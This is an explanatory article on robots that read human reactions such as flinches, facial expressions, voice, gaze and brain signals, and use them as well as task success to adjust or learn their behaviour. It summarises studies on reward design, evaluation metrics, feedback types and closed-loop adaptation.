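# Robots that respond to human reactions: using social feedback as well as task success

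## How robots are usually scored, and what a person's reaction adds

Engineers have mostly scored robots that work around people by what happens to the objects in the task. They check whether the box is packed or the shirt is folded, and count the successful attempts. A smaller line of research within human–robot interaction also measures how people nearby respond to the robot, such as whether they smile, frown, step back or speak sharply. Researchers in this area build robots that detect these responses through cameras and microphones and use them to choose or improve their actions.

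Suppose a robot arm hands a cup of water to someone at a table. It carries the cup without spilling, stops within reach and lets go once the person has hold of it, but the gripper comes in fast and close to the person's fingers, and the person flinches. The experimenter logs a success but not the flinch. Task success here means that the cup ended up in the person's hand, which depends on the state of the world and not on anyone's opinion. The flinch is a reaction, meaning anything a person's face, voice, body or attention does in response to the robot, whether or not the person means it as a message. Human response is how the people affected reacted, as measured by an instrument such as a camera or a questionnaire.

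Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Intent-Handover*, in which 30 people received everyday objects from a robot arm under four versions of its software. One version ignored which part of the object the person would need to hold, so the gripper might close on the handle of a cup that the person wanted to pour from. Another ignored the distance between the gripper and the receiving hand. People trusted the robot more when it left the part they needed free, felt safer when it kept clear of their hand, and found the handover most comfortable when it did both. Zhang and colleagues point out that an arm can deliver an object successfully and still leave the person to shift their grip before using it. Their evidence comes from questionnaires after every fifth handover, so it shows that people noticed the difference, but not whether a robot could have read it from their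 faces.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

Most research on robots that learn by trial and error starts from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state, such as the positions of the arm, the cup and the person's hand. The robot takes an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres forward. The world then changes to a new state, partly by chance, and the robot receives a number called a reward. The robot is trained to maximise its total reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it observes.

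In symbols, the process is a list ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The policy is π(a|s), the probability of choosing a in s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The return adds everything up:

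G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A robot learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected return. Suppose the cup robot receives a reward of 1 at the step when the person takes the cup and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A handover that finishes on the third step has a return of 0.9² = 0.81, and one that finishes on the fifth has 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so maximizing return favors faster handovers.

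"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. But a person's reactions can also depend on earlier events. Someone the robot arm startled a minute ago may flinch sooner now, so the state must include some record of that history for the assumption to hold.

The mathematics does not specify where R comes from. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) surveyed robots built to interact and communicate with people and found three kinds of reward: feedback or guidance from a person, internal drives that the robot has to keep in balance, and task performance by the robot or the person. Most of the studies they covered used human feedback. Research on robot arms that handle objects mostly relies on task performance.

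### Scoring by task success

*HyperSim* (2026) describes task success rate as the conventional measure for such arms. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for arms that follow instructions, gives a typical definition. Each attempt, or episode, scores 1 if the robot reached the physical goal with the requested object and in any required order, and 0 otherwise. Timeouts count as failures. The success rate is the share of attempts that score 1, so a robot that succeeds in 43 of 50 attempts has a success rate of 86%.

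Roboticists know that pass-or-fail scoring is coarse. An arm that fumbles at the last moment gets the same 0 as one that never came near the object, which is why *HyperSim* adds separate rates for reaching the right position and for succeeding at the first try. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives statistical methods for comparing policies on partial credit, total reward or smoothness of motion, and shows that partial credit can distinguish two policies in fewer trials than pass or fail. These refinements all add detail about the robot and the objects, so although a smoother arm may well startle people less, a smoothness score would not show whether it did.

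RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence, shows how well a robot can perform when it is scored only on task success. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, applied it to a vision–language–action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. A two-armed robot then practised folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. A person labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert took over the controls to correct a mistake.

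The reward uses only the outcome and the time taken:

- −1 for every step before the last;
- 0 on the last step, if the attempt succeeded;
- −C on the last step, if it failed, where C is a large penalty.

RECAP adds up the rewards from each step without discounting, so an attempt that succeeds after 300 steps scores −300, one that succeeds after 200 scores −200, and a failure scores far below either.

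A single score for each attempt doesn't show which movements helped. To find out, Amin and colleagues trained a second network, the value function, to predict the rest of the score from the camera images. On a successful attempt, this means predicting how many steps remain. If the network predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later predicts only 80, the estimate has fallen by 20, which is 10 more than the number of steps taken. The action at the start of that stretch therefore has an advantage of +10. Actions with an advantage above a threshold are labeled "Advantage: positive", and the rest are labeled "Advantage: negative". The expert's corrections always get the positive label. The policy trains on all of this data, good and bad, with the label as one of its inputs. When the robot is put to use, the label is set to positive.

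On the two hardest tasks, mixed laundry and espresso, this practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it learned from its own attempts. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

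People grade and teach the robot in this loop, but nobody's reaction to the robot enters the reward. That hardly matters for shirts on a table. Under the same formula, though, a 200-step cup delivery scores −200 whether or not the person flinches, and a brusque 150-step delivery scores higher. An engineer could add "without startling anyone" to the success criteria, but someone, or some program, would then have to read the person's reaction to decide whether they were startled.

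### What the flinch would add

A success label comes once, at the end of a task, but people react while the robot is still working, and sometimes they say what went wrong. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. The robot made 43 errors in front of them, some planned, and people visibly reacted to 42. For 58% of the errors, someone's remarks gave information beyond the fact that something had gone wrong. For example, one participant saw the robot drop a coffee capsule and doubted aloud that it could brew anything without one, but the robot continued and made hot water.

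The same recordings show why a reaction cannot replace the success label. People smiled at 60% of the errors, but in 62% of the interactions they also smiled for reasons unrelated to an error, either because the robot was working properly or at a companion, a passer-by or a phone. Grimaces were rarer but more informative, since they followed 21% of the errors and never appeared otherwise. The first visible reaction came on average 19 seconds after a person could have spotted the error, and this delay varied widely, so a robot that attributed the reaction to its latest movement would often be wrong. The participants were also curious volunteers, many of whom filmed the robot. People who use it every morning may react less, and repeat visitors in the study did start to pay less attention.

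### From affective computing to learning from reactions

Research on machines that respond to such signals got its name in 1995, when Picard's MIT Media Laboratory technical report *Affective Computing* defined the field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Picard (2010) began a later account of the field's origins with a newspaper article about the inventor Manfred Clynes, who used his "sentograph" to record small changes in how people pressed a button and found characteristic patterns for joy, sadness and anger. The 1995 report imagined a computer piano teacher that watches the pupil as well as the playing. It gives harder exercises to a pupil who is interested and doing well, and slows down and offers encouragement to one who is frustrated and making many errors. Picard also wrote that the system should try to maximise pleasure and interest while minimising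 distress, which makes the pupil's feelings part of the goal as well as something the system adjusts to.

Kismet, a robot head built at MIT in the 1990s, could recognize some human reactions from tone of voice. Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues gave it large eyes and an infant's proportions, partly so that people would speak to it in the exaggerated tones they use with babies, which are easier for a computer to tell apart. *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) describes how it used pitch and loudness, ignoring the words, to sort speech into approval, prohibition, calls for attention, soothing and neutral talk. It correctly classified 82% of 371 new utterances from the two women whose voices it was trained on, compared with about 20% for random guessing. It recognized 78 of 80 prohibitions. With five women who did not know the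 robot, speaking five different languages, it did clearly worse on soothing and calls for attention, in part because people tend to say the name "Kismet" with the same rise and fall of pitch as praise.

Scolding the robot Kismet changed the numbers representing its emotional state and made its face droop into a sad expression. It could also change the robot's behaviour. As of 2002, Breazeal and Aryananda planned to use praise and scolding as reinforcement for learning but had not yet done so.

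Researchers next developed ways for agents to learn from people's judgements. TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and colleagues modelled on clicker training for animals, let a person teach an agent with button presses alone. These presses are explicit feedback, meaning judgements the person gives on purpose. Later researchers used the trainer's facial expressions instead of button presses, but still asked the trainer to teach. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did not ask its participants to teach. They watched a simulated taxi whose earnings determined their pay, and knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions. A neural network then learned to estimate reward from the recorded faces. It was using implicit feedback, meaning information in reactions that nobody intended as instruction.

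A robot can use a person's reaction in three ways. It can treat the reaction as part of the state that determines its next action, so that the arm slows down when the person flinches. It can treat the reaction as the reward, so that each flinch lowers the reward and training makes the robot less likely to repeat what it did just before. Or it can treat the reaction as evidence about an unknown reward function, so that a flinch makes it more likely that this person wants the gripper further from their hand, and the robot plans the next handover accordingly.

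### AUC, F1 and Kendall's tau

All of these uses need a program that reads people's reactions, and researchers have to evaluate it. Accuracy alone can be misleading. If a robot errs in 5 of 100 video clips, a program that always answers "no error" is 95% accurate but detects none of the errors.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a program ranks clips when it gives higher scores to those more likely to show an error. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error clip scores higher than a randomly chosen clip without an error. Suppose two error clips score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary clips score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The error clip scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the ordering, so if a robot has to act on the scores, someone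 still has to choose the score at which it should stop.

F1 scores the alarms that result from such a choice. Suppose a robot makes ten errors and the program raises eight alarms, six of them correct. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 6/8 = 0.75. Recall, the share of errors caught, is 6/10 = 0.6. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) ≈ 0.67. This score means little unless the reader knows how common errors are. A program that raises an alarm at every clip also gets 0.67 if half the clips contain errors, but only 0.18 if a tenth of them do.

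Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), compares two rankings of the same items. It counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones −1, and random ones average 0. In the taxi game of Cui and colleagues, picking up a passenger earned 6 points, hitting a roadblock lost 1 and hitting a parked car lost 5. Someone who ranks the passenger first but swaps the other two gets two pairs right and one wrong, so τ = 1/3.

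Before training their network, the six authors tried its task themselves. They watched the participants' faces beside a disguised version of the game and ranked the three kinds of object by how rewarding each seemed. Their average τ was 0.21, with individual averages from −0.18 to 0.57, and only the best of the six did reliably better than chance. An average of 0.21 means they ordered about 1.8 of the three pairs correctly, compared with 1.5 by guessing.

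## What counts as a reaction

The flinch in the cup handover is a reaction because the robot arm provoked it. It is also a social signal, meaning observable behaviour, verbal or not, that carries information about a person's state, attitude or intention. People produce social signals whether or not a robot is nearby, so many of the facial expressions a camera records have nothing to do with the robot.

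Explicit feedback, such as a button press, a rating or a spoken correction, differs from implicit feedback because the person intends it as a judgement for the robot, but no sensor measures that intention directly.

### Hard cases

Suppose the person at the table frowns at a phone message while the robot is bringing the cup. The frown is a social signal but not a reaction to the robot, so it contains no feedback about the handover. A camera would record much the same muscle movement if the person were frowning at the gripper.

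Someone who sighs so that the robot will hear it and hurry up is giving explicit feedback, even though the robot still has to work out what the sigh means. If the sigh is meant for a colleague, the feedback is implicit, because the person isn't directing the judgement at the robot. A polite smile is also a deliberate reaction, but the person means to be courteous, so it may contain no information about how well the robot did.

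People step back from robots for several reasons. Someone who retreats because a robot arm came too close gives implicit feedback about distance, while someone who steps aside for a delivery robot may have no complaint. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that people adapt to passing robots like this without any explicit exchange of information.

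Pressing the emergency stop is harder to classify. The person acts on purpose and the command is unmistakable, but the aim is to prevent harm and not to teach, so the robot still has to infer what it was doing wrong. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, objects to methods that attach the same penalty to every intervention, because people may step in when they merely expect a mistake. Bıyık's group models the decision as a comparison, which in simplified form is:

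P(intervene) = Φ(Q_own − Q_robot − c)

Q_own is the value of what the person would do in the robot's place, Q_robot is the value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts Q_own − Q_robot − c into the probability that the person intervenes. Suppose Q_own is 5 and c is 1. A person who expects the robot's next action to be worth 2 intervenes with probability Φ(2) ≈ 0.98, and one who expects it to be worth 4.5 does so with probability Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31. Because Q_robot is the person's own forecast, they may also stop a safe movement that they wrongly expect to go badly.

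### Other meanings of "implicit"

Not all authors distinguish explicit from implicit feedback by intention alone. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, defines explicit feedback as feedback that is intended to guide the robot and has an apparent meaning, whereas a robot has to infer the meaning of implicit feedback. A deliberate sigh meets only the first condition, because the robot still has to infer what it means.

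In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat intention and form as separate dimensions. A person may intend to evaluate, instruct or describe, or may intend nothing. The form is explicit if the system can use the feedback directly, like a slider value, and implicit if a statistical model has to interpret it first. Telling a robot that you were not satisfied is therefore implicit feedback in their scheme, even though it is intentional. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also separates intent from explicitness, and notes that explicit information is easiest to learn from but implicit information is often much easier to get.

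In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon is unsure whether "good job, robot" is explicit or implicit feedback, because a sarcastic tone can reverse its meaning. If explicit feedback is defined by the person's intention to give it, sincere and sarcastic praise are both explicit, and interpreting the tone correctly is a separate problem.

Some authors call silence "implicit" feedback. Bıyık counts silence as positive feedback when a person who is present and able to intervene lets the robot carry on, and Metz and colleagues also allow that it can mean agreement. This only works if the person is paying attention. Candon cites earlier findings that people give less feedback as an interaction goes on and tend to stop once they are satisfied, so a silent user may be satisfied or bored.

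Candon also uses the word for physical actions in a shared task. In one experiment, a robot passes ingredients to a person who is assembling a pizza. Whenever the person acts, the learning program records that action as acceptable and the other actions available at that moment as rejected. Putting the cheese under the vegetables is evidence of how someone likes their pizza, but it may not be a response to the robot. Pushing aside an ingredient the robot has just handed over is a reaction, and Candon gave Robohub a similar example of implicit feedback.

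### Faces, heads, eyes, voices and bodies

Researchers describe facial movement with action units, each standing for the movement of particular muscles. Unit 12 is the lip corners moving up, unit 15 is the lip corners moving down, unit 2 is the outer brow rising and unit 45 is a blink. Researchers record a smile as activity in unit 12, without assuming that the person is happy.

That caution was justified in the taxi game. Cui and colleagues marked seven gestures by hand in their recordings: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Smiles made up a large share of these gestures but had no strong link to good or bad events. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. Frowns tended to go with losses and nods with gains.

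Gaze often shows what a person is attending to more than what they think of it. Bıyık reports that using eye tracking to find which parts of a scene matter made learning from demonstrations over 25% more data-efficient. Gaze can also help a robot judge whether someone who has not objected was watching.

Kismet could tell praise from prohibition by tone of voice, without understanding words. Words can carry much more information than tone, but a robot may discard most of it. Metz and colleagues describe a simple method that passes each remark to a sentiment classifier, which returns −1, 0 or +1. If someone told a household robot using this method to "use a different cleaner on that table", the robot would learn at most that the person was displeased, and nothing about the cleaner.

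A robot can detect posture and distance without seeing a person's face. It can record where the person stands, which way they are turned and how they are moving. Thompson and colleagues include all of these, along with gaze, gesture, facial expression and tone of voice, in a catalogue of attributes that can influence an interaction, which they drew from 27 robotics papers. The catalogue shows what researchers pay attention to, but not how reliably a robot can measure these attributes.

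### Brain signals

Someone can notice a robot's mistake without moving or speaking. Error-related potentials are changes in the brain's electrical activity that occur when a person perceives an error, and electrodes on the scalp can detect them. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have tried them in computer games and with simulated robots, mostly as a yes-or-no signal that supplements or replaces the reward. They are attractive partly because people who have difficulty moving or speaking could use them.

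Santaniello and colleagues instead used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light into the head to track changes in blood oxygen. The signal is slower than an electrical one but easier to locate in the brain. They used existing recordings of 21 people who had either watched a simulated arm pick up and place an object or steered it themselves. In the watching task, about half of the arm's actions were deliberately poor. A neural network trained on the brain data classified actions as optimal or not with F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72. With three grades of action, the scores fell to 0.47–0.50.

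The team then trained a new simulated robot partly on the recorded actions and tried three ways of using the network's output. The output helped most when they used it to adjust the robot's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total future reward from each action. Using it to choose which recordings the robot practised on most gave a modest gain, and adding it to the reward did little or nothing. The recordings helped most at the very start of training, and the brain signal made no difference once the robot succeeded in much more than 20% of its attempts.

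When the researchers deliberately corrupted the network's output, the gains shrank, which suggests that the output caused them. But a near-optimal program, not the participants, determined which actions counted as good, so the result does not show that the robot learned what anyone thought of it. Each learning curve also averages only five training runs, and the study involved no physical robot or live brain recording.

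### From camera frame to time window

Cameras produce images, but most learning programs for this purpose work on a much shorter list of numbers. Cui and colleagues went from one to the other as follows:

1. A camera records the person's face at 30 frames per second.
2. OpenFace, an open-source program, finds the face in each frame and outputs 35 numbers for the action units. Of these, 18 show whether a unit is active and 17 show how strongly. It also estimates the position and rotation of the head.
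3. Because people sit at different angles to the camera, the program subtracts a running average from the head measurements. It then applies a Fourier transform to the last 50 sets of measurements, which shows how fast the head is moving back and forth. Nods and shakes stand out as rhythms in different directions. This step gives another 54 numbers.
4. The program merges neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each number. If unit 12 reads 0.2, 1.9 and 0.7 in three frames, the merged frame reads 1.9. A brief movement therefore survives, which matters because some spontaneous expressions last less than half a second, or under 15 frames.
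5. A time window of 13 merged frames, with 89 numbers each, goes into a neural network. The network outputs a probability for each of the three rewards in the game.

Candon used a simpler summary in an online experiment where people played the arcade game Space Invaders alongside a computer-controlled partner. Webcams recorded 15 frames per second, and OpenFace processed them. Candon then calculated the average, maximum and variability of each action unit over the game, plus the variability of gaze and head movement. This reduces a whole game to 59 numbers but loses the order of events unless the researcher divides the game into parts. Candon recorded people at home, and had to exclude 166 of the 360 recruits because they withdrew, had a poor connection or did not appear in enough of the webcam footage.

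### Delay

A window has to cover the moment when the person reacts. In the taxi game, reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Observers could react early because they could see a taxi heading for a parked car. Even so, the best-performing version of the network used no frames from before the event, so its estimate always arrived a little late. This result comes from only 17 participants and may not hold elsewhere.

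People at the hallway coffee robot took an average of 19 seconds to show a first visible reaction, so a window that suits the taxi game would miss many of their reactions. A longer window creates another difficulty because it contains more of the robot's actions. In a second test by Cui and colleagues, a robot arm sorted objects for recycling and received a new motor command every 25 milliseconds. A window of 6.4 seconds, from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after, would contain 256 commands. Cui and colleagues suspected that people respond to larger units, such as picking up the wrong object, so they averaged the network's scores over each attempt. The average rates the attempt as a whole but doesn't show which part of it led to that rating.

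Blood-oxygen signals respond more slowly than faces do. Santaniello and colleagues used four-second windows and left properly accounting for the delay to future work.

### Attribution

Even with perfect timing, a robot may connect a reaction to the wrong cause. One player in Candon's online experiment suddenly looked confused and upset. A program could easily have taken this as criticism of her partner, but the game record showed that she had just lost her first life. Candon told Robohub that a robot should filter out such moments when it judges its own behaviour. The taxi study largely avoided this problem because its participants sat in an isolated room with nothing to do but watch the agent.

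To filter such moments out, a robot needs a record of what else was going on. Roboticists often call this the social context but seldom define it. Thompson and colleagues searched 27,843 articles published between 2012 and 2023 and found 58 that used the term prominently, four of which defined it. One of those definitions covers only the positions and speeds of others nearby, while another includes social roles and cultural norms. Thompson and colleagues propose defining social context as every attribute of the people and robots involved, their surroundings and the relationships between them that influences the interaction. If a robot is guiding a visitor through an office, this includes whether the staff at their desks are paying attention, since that may make the visitor speak more quietly. The definition is useful as a checklist, but it is so broad that an engineer still has to decide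 what the robot should record.

Candon tested whether some of this information helps. The computer-controlled partner came over to help early in one game and late in the other, and models predicted which behaviour each of 194 players preferred, if either. With the players' questionnaire answers alone, the best model reached an F1 of 0.52. Adding facial and head movements raised the best score to 0.56, and adding the game record raised it to 0.60. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.25. Each model score is the best of many versions, so part of these small improvements may be luck.

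A robot may also need to account for how long the person has been using it. In a laboratory version of the game, Candon added up the activity of all the action units as a rough measure of expressiveness. Players' faces moved more during the robot's first visit to help in the third game than during its third visit in the fourth game, although the robot did much the same thing both times. During a photo session with another robot, people became slightly less expressive over 24 robot actions, but the trend explained little of the variation. A still face late in a session may therefore mean that the novelty has worn off.

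### Reminding people to give feedback

Candon told Robohub that relying on implicit feedback alone had proved very hard, which led to research on combining it with explicit feedback, such as button presses. Button presses are easier to interpret, but people busy with their own task tend to make few of them. In the laboratory version of the game, Candon and colleagues tested whether a robot could get more presses by asking for them.

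Seventy-two people each played six games beside a small humanoid robot called Nao, which controlled a second spaceship. They could press one key to praise the robot and another to criticise it. In the third and fourth games, the robot's ship began crossing to the player's side of the screen to help, and the robot gave one spoken reminder per game. Half of the players heard it before the first crossing and half after the ship had returned. In the reminder, the robot asked some players for feedback so that "I am a better player" and others so that "we are a better team".

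The early reminder worked better. In the ten seconds after it, players gave feedback at 22 presses a minute, compared with 12 after the late reminder. The robot was doing different things in those two periods, so Candon also compared the same ten seconds of the game in both groups, when only the early group had just heard a reminder. The rates were 22 and 7 presses a minute, or roughly four presses and one press in the ten seconds. Players also took about three seconds to respond to the early reminder and about six to respond to the late one. The effect was brief, and timing made no significant difference to the feedback rate over whole games. Players also responded less to the reminder in the fourth game than in the third.

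Talking about the team did not significantly change how often people gave feedback, but it made them agree more strongly that their feedback had been helpful (5.7 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and less strongly that the robot was annoying (1.8 against 2.4 on the same scale).

The timing result is less certain because the two groups already differed in how much feedback they gave in the first two games, before any reminder. Candon adjusted for four characteristics that accounted for this gap, including how often people pressed the keys in the tutorial, but chose those characteristics after seeing the gap. The difference within the same ten seconds is still large enough that the reminder probably had an effect. But the experiment measured only how much feedback people gave, and about 84% of all presses were praise, so a robot that reminds people more often might mainly get more praise.

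## Adjusting on the spot without learning

A robot can use a reaction without learning anything from it. If it ignores the people around it, its policy has the form π(action | task state), where the task state includes things like the positions of the arm and the cup. Conditioning on a reaction means giving the policy the reaction as a further input:

π(action | task state, reaction)

Suppose a robot is handing a person a cup, and its gripper is 20 centimetres from their hand. Under the first policy, the robot moves forward at full speed whatever the person does. Under the second, it moves at full speed if the person is still and at a third of that speed if they have just flinched. Both policies have the same goal of getting the cup into the person's hand. The flinch slows the robot but doesn't change the second policy, so if the person sits still tomorrow, the robot will approach at full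 speed again.

Training on reactions would change the policy, so after enough flinches the robot would approach slowly from the start. A policy conditioned on reactions can also be learned, for example by copying people who slow down when someone flinches. But a robot that receives reactions as input may not respond to them. If training rewards only fast deliveries, and people who flinch take the cup as quickly as anyone else, the robot will probably learn to ignore flinches.

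### The closed loop

A robot that adjusts to people repeats a cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding, acting and checking again. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the robot's action can change the person's next reaction, which then affects the robot's next action. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SocioGesture*, built one for a humanoid robot that greets people and should leave them alone if they are busy. Some of the gestures it recognises are not reactions to the robot, since a person may already be on the phone when it arrives, but the loop treats them all alike:

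1. A camera on the robot takes 30 frames per second. Software finds each person and estimates the positions of 53 joints, 42 of them in the hands, with a confidence score for each joint.
2. A small neural network takes the last 16 frames, or about half a second, and assigns a probability to each of ten gestures.
3. If the highest probability is above 0.7, the program looks up the matching behaviour. Otherwise it starts no new action.
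4. The robot carries out the behaviour. It comes no closer than one metre, and leaves at least five seconds between actions.
5. The camera keeps running, so someone who beckoned the robot over can still raise a hand to stop it. Unless stop gestures are exempt from the five-second rule, though, the robot could be slow to obey.

The joint confidence scores help the network distinguish a hidden hand from a still one, but the training data matters more. When Fu and colleagues masked both hands in their test data, a network trained only on complete skeletons recognised 32% of gestures, while one also trained on skeletons with missing joints recognised 85%.

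Processing takes 25 milliseconds per frame with one person in view and 42 with three. The person still has to hold the gesture for a good part of the half-second window, and the robot then has to move. For unplanned reactions, the person is usually the slowest part of the loop. With the hallway coffee robot, the person's delay averaged 19 seconds, so a faster processor would have made almost no difference. Processing speed matters more when someone raises a hand to stop a moving robot.

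### Holding back when unsure

Fu and colleagues tested the whole loop with five people it had never seen, who performed each gesture three times.

| What the robot should do | Robot did it (of 15) | Network recognised the gesture (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a busy person alone | 15 | 15 |
| Return a wave | 14 | 15 |
| Halt at a stop sign | 14 | 15 |
| Come over and return a salute | 14 | 15 |
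| Come when beckoned | 13 | 15 |
| Go up to someone who stands idle, facing it | 13 | 14 |
| Wait while someone is on the phone | 11 | 13 |
| Go up to someone who faces it, scratching their head | 10 | 15 |
| Come over and shake an offered hand | 9 | 15 |
| Come over and acknowledge a thumbs up | 6 | 14 |
| Total (of 150) | 119 | 146 |

The network recognised 97.3% of the gestures, but the robot did the right thing in only 79.3% of trials. Most of the difference arose because the network's best guess was often correct but fell below the 0.7 confidence threshold for the robot to act. The robot acted in 121 trials and was right in 119 of them (98.3%). It did not act in the other 29.

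The threshold depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with doing nothing. Suppose a correct action is worth b, a wrong one costs c, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the network's best guess has probability p of being right, acting is worthwhile on average when

pb > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(b + c).

A threshold of 0.7 is right if a wrong action does about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That ratio is plausible for a greeter robot, because failing to return a thumbs up does little harm, while walking up to someone who has waved it away is rude and may be dangerous.

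The same formula suggests that different gestures need different thresholds. A needless halt does little harm. If that harm is a quarter of the benefit of a correct halt, the robot should halt whenever p is above 0.2. *SocioGesture* uses 0.7 for every gesture. None of the 15 stop gestures made the robot approach, but one did not make it halt. Not acting on an uncertain gesture is cautious if the robot is standing still, but a robot already walking towards someone will keep walking if it ignores a probable stop signal.

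The formula also assumes that p is accurate, so that guesses with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. The participants made one clear gesture at a time, so 0.7 may have been stricter than necessary for them. The same network was right 87.9% of the time on recordings of continuous movement, so more of its confident guesses might be wrong in a crowd.

The robot responded correctly to 64% of the handshakes, salutes and thumbs up, even though the network recognised 44 of the 45. Fu and colleagues added these three gestures later, using only 67 short clips from earlier interactions. More examples might raise the network's confidence, so the robot would hold back less often at the same threshold.

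### Getting a clearer signal

A robot that is unsure can also try to find out more. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, using a rubbish bin on wheels in a university café. Over five days, a researcher secretly steered the bin towards people 106 times, sometimes from behind or during a conversation. People threw something away in 42 cases, and the bin left in the other 64.

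Bu and colleagues used the recordings to develop a program that could make the researcher's decisions. For each two-second clip, the program chooses to approach, leave or "probe", which means carrying on as before and seeing how the person responds. A simple detector first checks for a sudden turn of the head, or for someone within 1.2 metres who has shown no sign of noticing the robot. If it finds either, a vision–language model, a large neural network that can describe video in words, examines the clip. In 30 test encounters, this reduced calls to the large model from 487 to 129. The detector picked the right moment for 43 of the 53 people, compared with 18 for a rule based on distance alone.

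In one version, the model analyses each clip five times and the program measures how far the answers disagree:

u = 1 − (votes for the most common answer)/5

The value u is the share of analyses that differ from the majority. If four analyses indicate that the person wants to interact and one indicates otherwise, u is 0.2. When u is too high, the program probes for more information. An expert reviewed 108 clips in which someone had turned their head, and judged 60% of the model's descriptions and 74% of the chosen actions to be correct. The model could describe a detail incorrectly and still correctly identify that someone wanted to be left alone.

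Probing worked less well as a fallback. The program probed in 22 clips because of high disagreement, and the expert considered this appropriate in only 10. Probing also imposes on people, because the bin stays near someone who may already have looked away. Bu and colleagues noticed that people repeat a signal when the robot misses it, for example with a second dismissive look, which gives the robot another chance but makes the person do extra work. The program ran only on recordings, so nobody could respond to its choices, and the test could not show whether probing would have produced a clearer signal.

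A robot that is already talking to someone can ask them for feedback. Axelsson and Skantze (2019) built a robot that adapted its talk about a painting to the listener. People found it more engaging than a version that did not adapt, but remembered no more of what it told them. In *Do You Follow?*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) tested a fully automatic version that classified listeners' speech and head movements as positive, negative or neutral.

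Suppose the robot explains when the commander of the French army was born and how he died, and the listener shakes their head. The robot then speaks 10% more slowly and cuts the number of facts it gives at a time by one. It also stops assuming that the listener knows who the commander was, and goes back to explaining that he was the Duke of Anjou. A nod has the opposite effects, though the robot never speaks faster than its normal speed. If it gets no clear response, it looks at the listener and asks something like "Did you get that?" If the listener still doesn't respond clearly, the robot counts the response as negative.

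Bıyık's method treats silence as approval if the person could have intervened. A presenter has reason to assume the opposite, because repeating a fact takes only a few seconds, and a listener who has missed a fact may not follow the next one.

Of 43 people who heard both an adaptive and a fixed presentation, 60% preferred the adaptive one and 37% the fixed one. They rated the adaptive robot as more flexible and human-like, but not as more competent. They knew beforehand which version would respond to them, which may have influenced their answers. With the adaptive robot, they did better on general questions, such as the painting's title, but worse on questions about details. Several said the robot made them feel stressed, and one said its questions made him forget what it had just told him, so asking questions to check understanding can interfere with it.

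### Copying people who respond well

The greeter and the presenter follow rules that engineers wrote. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead trained vision–language–action models to copy how a person steered a two-armed robot. The study collected 164 hours of demonstrations in which a second person worked beside the robot, handed it things or pointed to what it should move. The second person appears in the robot's camera images, so the models receive their movements as input, but nothing scores how they feel about the robot.

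The team found that the demonstrations had to include situations in which the right action depended on what the person did, not just a person in the picture. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the demonstrators paused when the other person reached into the robot's space, and the policy trained on these recordings often hit the person. When the demonstrators pulled the arms back instead, the policy learned to retreat. In tasks where a person points at a container, the person at first always pointed right after the instruction, and the trained policy began to move before it had seen the gesture. The team then had people wait for varying times, up to 30 seconds, before pointing. After that, the policy waited for the gesture even when it took four minutes to come.

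One of the trained models, π0.5, retreated in all 92 cases where a person's arm entered its working space during two sorting and packing tasks. When Song and colleagues trained it on the same tasks with nobody else present, it collided with people far more often. The policy for the pointing task relied on a person's gesture, so it kept waiting for one when no one was in the room. Adding demonstrations without a person solved this and also improved the results when a person was there.

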